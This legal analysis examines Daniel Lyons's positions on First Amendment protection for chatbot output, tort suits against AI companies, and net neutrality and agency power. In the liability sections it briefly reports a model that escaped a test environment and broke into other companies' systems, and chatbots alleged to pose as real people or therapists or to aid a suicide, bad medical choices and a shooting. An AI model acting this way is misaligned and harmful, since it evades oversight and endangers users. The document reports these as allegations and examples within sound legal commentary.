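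The parents' last claim, that the app failed to check ages, differs from the others because it depends on the chatbot's messages only to prove causation. A judge can tell whether the app checks ages without reading any messages, and Lyons lists content-neutral age verification among the rules that may survive. But to win damages, the parents must also prove that the missing check caused the injury, and it did so only because of what the chatbot said.

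### Words or design

*Garcia* raised the same difficulty. Conway let the design claims proceed because she reasoned that the conversations would not have happened without the defects. Another court used the opposite reasoning when it dismissed a suit against Netflix over *13 Reasons Why*, a series about a teenager's suicide. The family had blamed Netflix's algorithm, but the court wrote, "Without the content, there would be no claim."

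Both statements can be true of the same case, because an injury can depend on both the words and the missing safeguard. A more useful question is what the company would have to change. An age check can leave conversations with adults unchanged, so the listener argument has little force against it. A duty to stop the characters from sounding human would change the output itself, and a court could more easily call that content-based. With the word "entirely," Lyons treats all of Garcia's complaints alike, although some fit the part of his own scheme that he thinks can survive. *TikTok v. Garland* also helps Garcia, because the Court upheld a law on the government's content-neutral justification even though the government had also offered a content-based one.

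An age check is not automatically content-neutral, however. The law in *Brown* banned the sale of violent video games to minors, and the Court treated it as content-based because it singled out violent games. Garcia's age claim resembles that law if she argued that children need protection from sexual or suicidal messages, but it is closer to neutral if she argued that any simulated companion can harm a child, whatever the conversation is about. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring some pornographic sites to verify ages, but it relied on the government's power to keep minors away from sexual material that is obscene for them, reasoning that would not extend to a conversation about despair.

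*Snyder* is also a weaker precedent than Lyons suggests. The picketers stood on public land and their signs dealt mostly with public issues, and the Court relied heavily on both facts. A private role-play with a fourteen-year-old has neither feature. Besides, the claim in *Snyder* was for intentional infliction of emotional distress, the one claim Conway had already dismissed.

Other precedents support Lyons's conclusion better. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026), by a writer for FIRE, describes the case of Sheila Watters, who sued the maker of Dungeons & Dragons after her son's suicide. She said he had become so absorbed in the game that he could no longer separate it from reality. The Sixth Circuit ruled against her because the alleged harm came from the game's stories and not from the physical product. A California court likewise rejected a suit blaming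 a suicide on an Ozzy Osbourne song. Neither case depended on public issues. But unlike a song, which is the same for every listener, a chatbot replies to one person, who may have just written that he wants to die. This difference bears on whether the harm was foreseeable and is the best reason to doubt that the older cases settle the new ones.

Lyons also does not discuss Garcia's deceptive trade practices claim, which Conway allowed to proceed. The claim concerned characters that insisted they were real people and others that posed as therapists. The First Amendment does not protect fraud, so part of this claim might survive even if all of the chatbot output counted as speech.

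### Negligent advice

In 1988 two people picked and ate mushrooms that *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* had identified as safe, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher, and in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* the Ninth Circuit ruled against them. As Tone explains, the court held that product liability law covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas in it, and that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts. The judges based their decision on tort law and mentioned the First Amendment only as a "gentle tug" towards the same result.

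Lyons's test would lead to the same result under a stricter standard. A court can't decide whether advice was negligent without reading it, so a claim for negligent advice would be content-based and face strict scrutiny. The same would be true of a suit against a doctor who tells a patient to take ten times the safe dose, yet courts routinely hear such cases. Tone explains them by the special relationship between a professional and a patient, which creates a duty of care that a publisher doesn't have. Lyons makes no such exception in either of his posts.

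Lyons's closing paragraph states a narrower principle, that courts may not use tort law as "an indirect means to punish disfavored messages". That principle would not bar ordinary negligence claims, such as a malpractice suit over a wrong dose, because they don't punish anyone for a message. If this is what Lyons means, he needs another argument against Garcia, who was suing over her son's death and not over an opinion she disliked.

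A pending case that a Florida pastor filed against OpenAI in July 2026 tests the point. He claims that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, made him put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He is much like the patient in Lyons's first post, except that the answer he got was allegedly wrong. Tone would treat most chatbot answers like a book or a stranger's advice, which the listener takes at his own risk. He bases the comparison to a stranger on a 1959 Pennsylvania case in which a man drowned after another man taunted him into jumping into a flooded trench. The court presumed "an adult in full possession of all his mental faculties", a description that does not fit a fourteen-year-old, though it may fit the pastor.

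### Whose speech is it?

After *Anderson v. TikTok*, a company that calls its output its own expression risks losing Section 230 immunity. Lyons's listener argument partly avoids this risk, because the company can assert its users' right to receive the output without claiming to be the speaker. Conway allowed Character Technologies to make that argument.

That would remove the contradiction, but Section 230 still wouldn't protect the company, because denying that it is the author doesn't show that another information content provider is. If nobody is the author, a possibility Lyons's first post allows, the statute's wording doesn't cover the output. So a developer could consistently claim First Amendment protection for a false sentence about a dentist, lose because defamation is unprotected, and have no Section 230 defence.

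### Suits still in progress

One tracker that Tone cites counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argued it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack has since told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect the company. On October 16 Tech Justice Law announced three more suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a fifteen-year-old. No appeals court appears to have decided whether chatbot output is speech.

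Lyons's posts do not cover the shooting case. His list of unprotected speech omits speech integral to a crime, which might include detailed help with a particular attack. Tone accepts that category but doubts that a developer could foresee what one user among millions would do. He also distinguishes a system's speech from its actions. He thinks ordinary tort law can apply to his example of the latter, an OpenAI model that escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. Lyons's two posts deal only with output that people read or see, so they give no direct guidance on the actions of AI agents.

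### Computer-generated images of child abuse

Lyons wants less protection than the courts now give on one subject, computer-generated child pornography. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects such material if it is not obscene, because no real child is abused in making it. In his second post, Lyons says in one sentence that the Court should reconsider this in light of AI, and refers to an earlier argument of his without repeating it. His concern goes back at least to the spring of 2023, since Calvert (2024), in *Generative AI and Child Sexual Abuse Material*, credits him with predicting the problem fourteen months earlier.

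Calvert was writing about Steven Anderegg, whom federal prosecutors accused of using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children who do not exist, and of sending some to a minor. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of one of the four charges, possession. The opinion, in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), starts from *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which held that people may possess obscene material in their own homes. The government argued that such images help abusers groom children and make it harder to prove that other images show real victims. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had rejected those arguments in *Ashcroft* and they had no power to overrule that decision. The charges of producing, distributing and transferring the images remain.

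Two of the three judges added that guidance from the Supreme Court would help. They noted that generated images can now be almost indistinguishable from photographs, and that researchers had found real abuse images in a major training dataset, so making "virtual" images may involve real victims. Their comments give Lyons's request some support. But overruling *Ashcroft* would not by itself settle Anderegg's case, because his images were allegedly obscene and *Stanley* would still protect possession at home unless the Court made an exception, as it did in 1990 for images of real children. The request is also in some tension with the end of the same post, where Lyons writes that the constitutional questions AI raises "are familiar ones".

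## From net neutrality to AI statutes

Lyons formed many of his views on regulation during the long dispute over net neutrality, the principle that a broadband company should carry internet traffic without blocking it, slowing it or charging extra to speed it up. He favours light-touch regulation for broadband, which relies first on markets and general law, with few rules written in advance for a particular technology. He also objects to the FCC making the net neutrality rules, because he thinks Congress should decide such questions.

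### Title I or Title II

The FCC's power over broadband depends on whether broadband counts as a "telecommunications service" or an "information service" under the Communications Act. A telecommunications service carries customers' messages, as telephone service does. Title II of the act makes its provider a common carrier, so the FCC can regulate the provider's terms and prices. An information service lets customers acquire, store or retrieve information via telecommunications. It falls under Title I, which gives the FCC much less power.

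Broadband fits both labels fairly well, since a subscriber pays a company to carry data and can then retrieve what is on a website. So the FCC has switched between them, as Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* recounts. The FCC adopted rules in 2010 without moving broadband to Title II, and a federal appeals court struck most of them down in January 2014 because they treated broadband companies as common carriers anyway. The agency moved broadband to Title II in 2015 under President Obama, reversed itself in 2017 under President Trump, and restored the 2015 approach in 2024 under President Biden. The Sixth Circuit set the 2024 order aside on January 2, 2025.

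The appeals court in Washington had upheld both the 2015 order and its repeal. It could do so because *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Brand X* (2005) let an agency change its reading and still receive deference, and the Yale Journal on Regulation describes how the FCC relied on both decisions at each reversal. In 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. Brownstein's *Sixth Circuit Blocks Net Neutrality* quotes the Sixth Circuit as writing, "Applying Loper Bright means we can end the FCC's vacillations." The court decided that broadband is an information service because people buy it to reach services online.

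In an AEI post, *The Sixth Circuit Strikes Net Neutrality* (2025), Lyons celebrated the ruling as a victory for both technology policy and administrative law, writing that "our long national nightmare is over." He argued that *Chevron* had encouraged agencies to stretch old statutes to reach the policies they wanted. Each new administration then reversed the last one, and the courts had to accept that the same words now meant something else. After *Loper Bright*, anyone who wants to make broadband companies common carriers has to persuade Congress.

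Lyons is right that the FCC can no longer win just by showing that its latest reading is reasonable. But *Loper Bright* leaves the meaning of the statute for courts to decide. Lyons quotes Justice Antonin Scalia on the act's ambiguity, and Scalia concluded in his *Brand X* dissent that cable companies selling broadband did offer a telecommunications service. A judge who owes the FCC no deference could still agree with Scalia. The three judges' ruling supports Lyons's view of broadband only because they read the definitions as he does.

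One of his supporting arguments is weaker. Lyons takes the FCC's promise to waive many Title II requirements for broadband as a sign that Congress never meant Title II to cover broadband. But in 1996 Congress itself directed the FCC to waive common carrier requirements it finds unnecessary, so waivers are an ordinary part of the scheme.

Lyons also blames the FCC for losing a chance to settle the matter. Before the 2015 order, House Republicans had offered a bill that would have restricted blocking, slowing and paid priority while keeping broadband out of Title II. The FCC adopted its order anyway. After the 2016 election, Lyons called this "regulatory hubris" and said the order was unlikely to survive the new administration, according to the summaries of his commentaries on the Benton Institute's *Daniel Lyons* page. The FCC repealed the order a year later. His criticism would hold even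 if net neutrality were good policy, because a statute would have been harder to undo than an FCC order.

### Are the rules good policy?

Lyons thinks net neutrality rules are mostly bad policy because they stop broadband companies from trying new ways to sell their service. His working paper *Innovations in Mobile Broadband Pricing* (2014) argued that rules meant to encourage innovation by websites and apps reduce innovation by the companies that connect people to them. One of his examples was MetroPCS, a wireless company whose budget plan included YouTube but no other video streaming. The plan drew a net neutrality complaint, as Technology Liberation Front's *New Mercatus Paper from Daniel Lyons about Wireless Net Neutrality* (2014) recounts.

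Much of Lyons's argument concerns zero-rating, in which a phone company doesn't count certain content against a customer's data cap. T-Mobile noticed that many customers were exceeding their caps by streaming music, so it zero-rated music and later video. Lyons told Boston College Law School Magazine that this helped the company rise from fourth to third place in the American market and helped lead to plans with no caps. He isn't troubled by "fast lanes" either, and compares them to paying for priority mail.

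Lyons would leave any abuses to antitrust law, applied case by case. A plaintiff would have to show that a company had market power and that it had harmed consumers. He thought both unlikely in mobile data, where several companies compete and a customer who dislikes one plan can buy another. He also doubted that giving away internet access harms anyone. His argument about competition is weaker for home broadband, because many American households have only one or two wired providers.

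Supporters of net neutrality rules worry about what a company can do when it controls the connection between its customers and everyone else. Progressive Hub's *The Death of Net Neutrality Is a Bad Omen* gives the example of a cable company that sells television and so has a reason to slow down YouTube, though it concedes that the company is unlikely to do so immediately.

Zero-rating is a subtler case because the company doesn't slow any traffic. In *T-Mobile's Binge On Violates Key Net Neutrality Principles*, Stanford law professor Barbara van Schewick (2016) examined T-Mobile's video offer, which let customers stream from 42 providers, including Netflix and Hulu, without using their data. Stanford CIS's *Net neutrality advocates target zero-rated offerings from Verizon, T-Mobile, others* reports her objection that T-Mobile's technical requirements "categorically exclude" some other providers.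 A viewer close to her data cap will probably choose video that doesn't count toward it, so an excluded service can lose her even if she likes it better. This partly answers Lyons's point about giving access away, because customers who gain today may later have fewer services to choose from.

Goodman (2017), a Rutgers law professor, takes a position between them. She warns that a blanket ban on zero-rating can be regressive, especially where zero-rating poses little risk to competition among online services. She finds a ban more appropriate where that risk is great and users gain few new opportunities for expression. Like Lyons, she wants to distinguish between plans, but she would not rely on antitrust law alone to do so.

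The evidence on investment gives Lyons some support. Truth on the Market's *Net Neutrality Rule Goes Down, Other Regs May Follow* (2025) cites peer-reviewed research which found that net neutrality rules slow the building of fibre connections. It adds that speeds rose and prices fell after the repeal took effect in 2018. These changes show that broadband could improve without federal rules, but not that the repeal caused the improvement. California also had its own net neutrality rules for part of that time.

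### Bastiat and unseen costs

Lyons put his objection in more general terms in an April 2025 AEI post, *Bastiat and What is Not Seen in Tech Policy*, which starts from an 1850 essay by the French economist Frédéric Bastiat. In the essay, a boy breaks a shop window, and onlookers console the owner by saying that the repair gives a glazier work. Bastiat replied that the owner would otherwise have spent the six francs on something else, perhaps a pair of shoes, and that the onlookers overlook the shoemaker's lost sale because they don't see it.

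Lyons applies this to the fairness doctrine for broadcasters. Viewers could see balanced programmes but not the ones that broadcasters never made for fear of breaking the rule. The FCC repealed the doctrine in 1987 partly out of concern about this effect. He thinks net neutrality had the same flaw, because people could see how it benefited websites and apps but not which services were missing. He worried in particular about network slicing, a 5G technique that gives different users different network performance and might have broken the rule against paid priority.

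His main example is a phone plan from 2014. By his account, Sprint wanted to sell unlimited talk and text with one social media app for less than the price of full internet access, but "scrapped the idea" when critics said it violated net neutrality.

The record is less clear. Sprint did announce the plan, under its Virgin Mobile brand. ABC News' *What Sprint's New Wireless Plan Says About the Future of Mobile* (2014) gives the price as $6.98 for a base plan with 20 minutes of calls and 20 texts, plus $5 for unlimited use of Facebook, Twitter, Instagram or Pinterest. Techdirt's *Pay Different Prices To Access Different Sites* (2014) did attack it as the sort of plan that defenders of broadband companies had said nobody would want to sell. But The Christian Science Monitor's *Virgin Mobile smartphone plan* noted at the time that the FCC did not regulate net neutrality on wireless networks.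 Lyons was also more cautious in an earlier account in the law school magazine, where he said that Sprint had launched the plan and then quickly dropped it, "presumably" because it expected new rules. That may well have been the reason, but poor sales could also explain the decision.

If Sprint did drop the plan because of the coming rules, the loss to customers depends on how many would have bought it. Lyons had hoped to buy it for his daughter, who mostly used her phone for Instagram and kept exceeding the family's data cap. If full internet access cost $30 a month, a customer like her would have saved about $18 by taking the $11.98 version. The rules would then have cost customers $1.8 million a month if there were 100,000 like her, or $180,000 if there were 10,000. The plan wasn't on sale long enough to show the actual number. An economist could try to estimate it from demand abroad,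 where Lyons says such plans thrived, but people in a poorer country may buy a one-app plan because they can't afford anything better.

Now suppose that two programmers are thinking of starting a rival to Instagram. They decide not to build it because those 100,000 customers couldn't open it on their phones without buying a bigger plan. Lyons counts competition among websites and apps as one of the visible benefits of net neutrality, but the loss of this app is as hard to see as the loss of a phone plan. It may even be harder, since Sprint knew which plan it had dropped and could complain to the FCC, whereas the programmers never started a company.

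Bastiat's parable therefore gives regulators a reason to look for hidden costs on both sides, but it does not establish which are larger. Lyons needs evidence to establish that, and his broadband subsidy example comes closer to providing it than the Sprint plan does. Congress set aside $42.5 billion to extend broadband to places without it, and the agency in charge gave priority to fibre. Satellite and fixed wireless service have since improved, and Lyons says they can cost a fraction as much as fibre. A critic can check that claim by comparing bids for the same area.

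### Congress, agencies and the states

Lyons's preference for Congress goes further than *Loper Bright*. That case stops an agency from claiming power that a statute does not give it. The nondelegation doctrine applies even when Congress meant to give the agency that power. In theory it forbids Congress to delegate its lawmaking power, but in practice courts require only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes on this ground, both in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

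That case concerned the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises telephone and internet service for rural areas, schools and libraries. As SCOTUSblog explains, telecommunications companies pay into it at a rate that changes every quarter and pass the cost on to customers. Consumers' Research, a conservative group, argued that the charge was a tax and that Congress had set no limit on how much the FCC could raise.

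Lyons wrote that this argument matched his view of what the law should be, but after the hearing he expected it to lose. *The Supreme Court Seems Unlikely to Revive Nondelegation Doctrine in FCC Case* (2025) notes that the statute lets the FCC raise only what is "sufficient" for the programme, which several justices thought was enough guidance. The challengers' lawyer had also conceded that a cap of $1 trillion would satisfy him. Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett wondered why such a high cap would be constitutional when a limit based on the programme's needs was not. Lyons also thought the challengers had made a tactical mistake by claiming they would win under existing precedent, which was very permissive, and never explaining why the Court should overrule it.

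His prediction was correct. On June 27, 2025, the Court ruled 6–3 for the FCC, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, and approved the fund's use of a private company to administer it. Kavanaugh and Barrett both joined the majority. Justice Samuel Alito, whom Lyons had described as worried about the consequences of ruling against the fund, dissented with Justices Neil Gorsuch and Clarence Thomas. Congress can therefore still pass a broad statute and leave an agency to work out much of the detail, though Lyons would prefer it to delegate less.

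States can still regulate a field when the FCC cannot. Lyons pointed out that the Sixth Circuit's ruling "reopens the door" for states such as California, which has a net neutrality law, and New York, which has rules on affordable broadband. A company that escapes one federal rule may then face several state ones. In 2016 he had defended the states when the FCC tried to override their limits on city-run broadband networks. He argued that a federal agency needs proper legal authority to displace state law, however good its policy. His argument does not settle when Congress, which has that authority, should use it.

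Lyons has no known writing on the EU's AI Act, on copyright and fair use in AI training, or on federal preemption of state AI laws. Members of both parties have considered such preemption (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).
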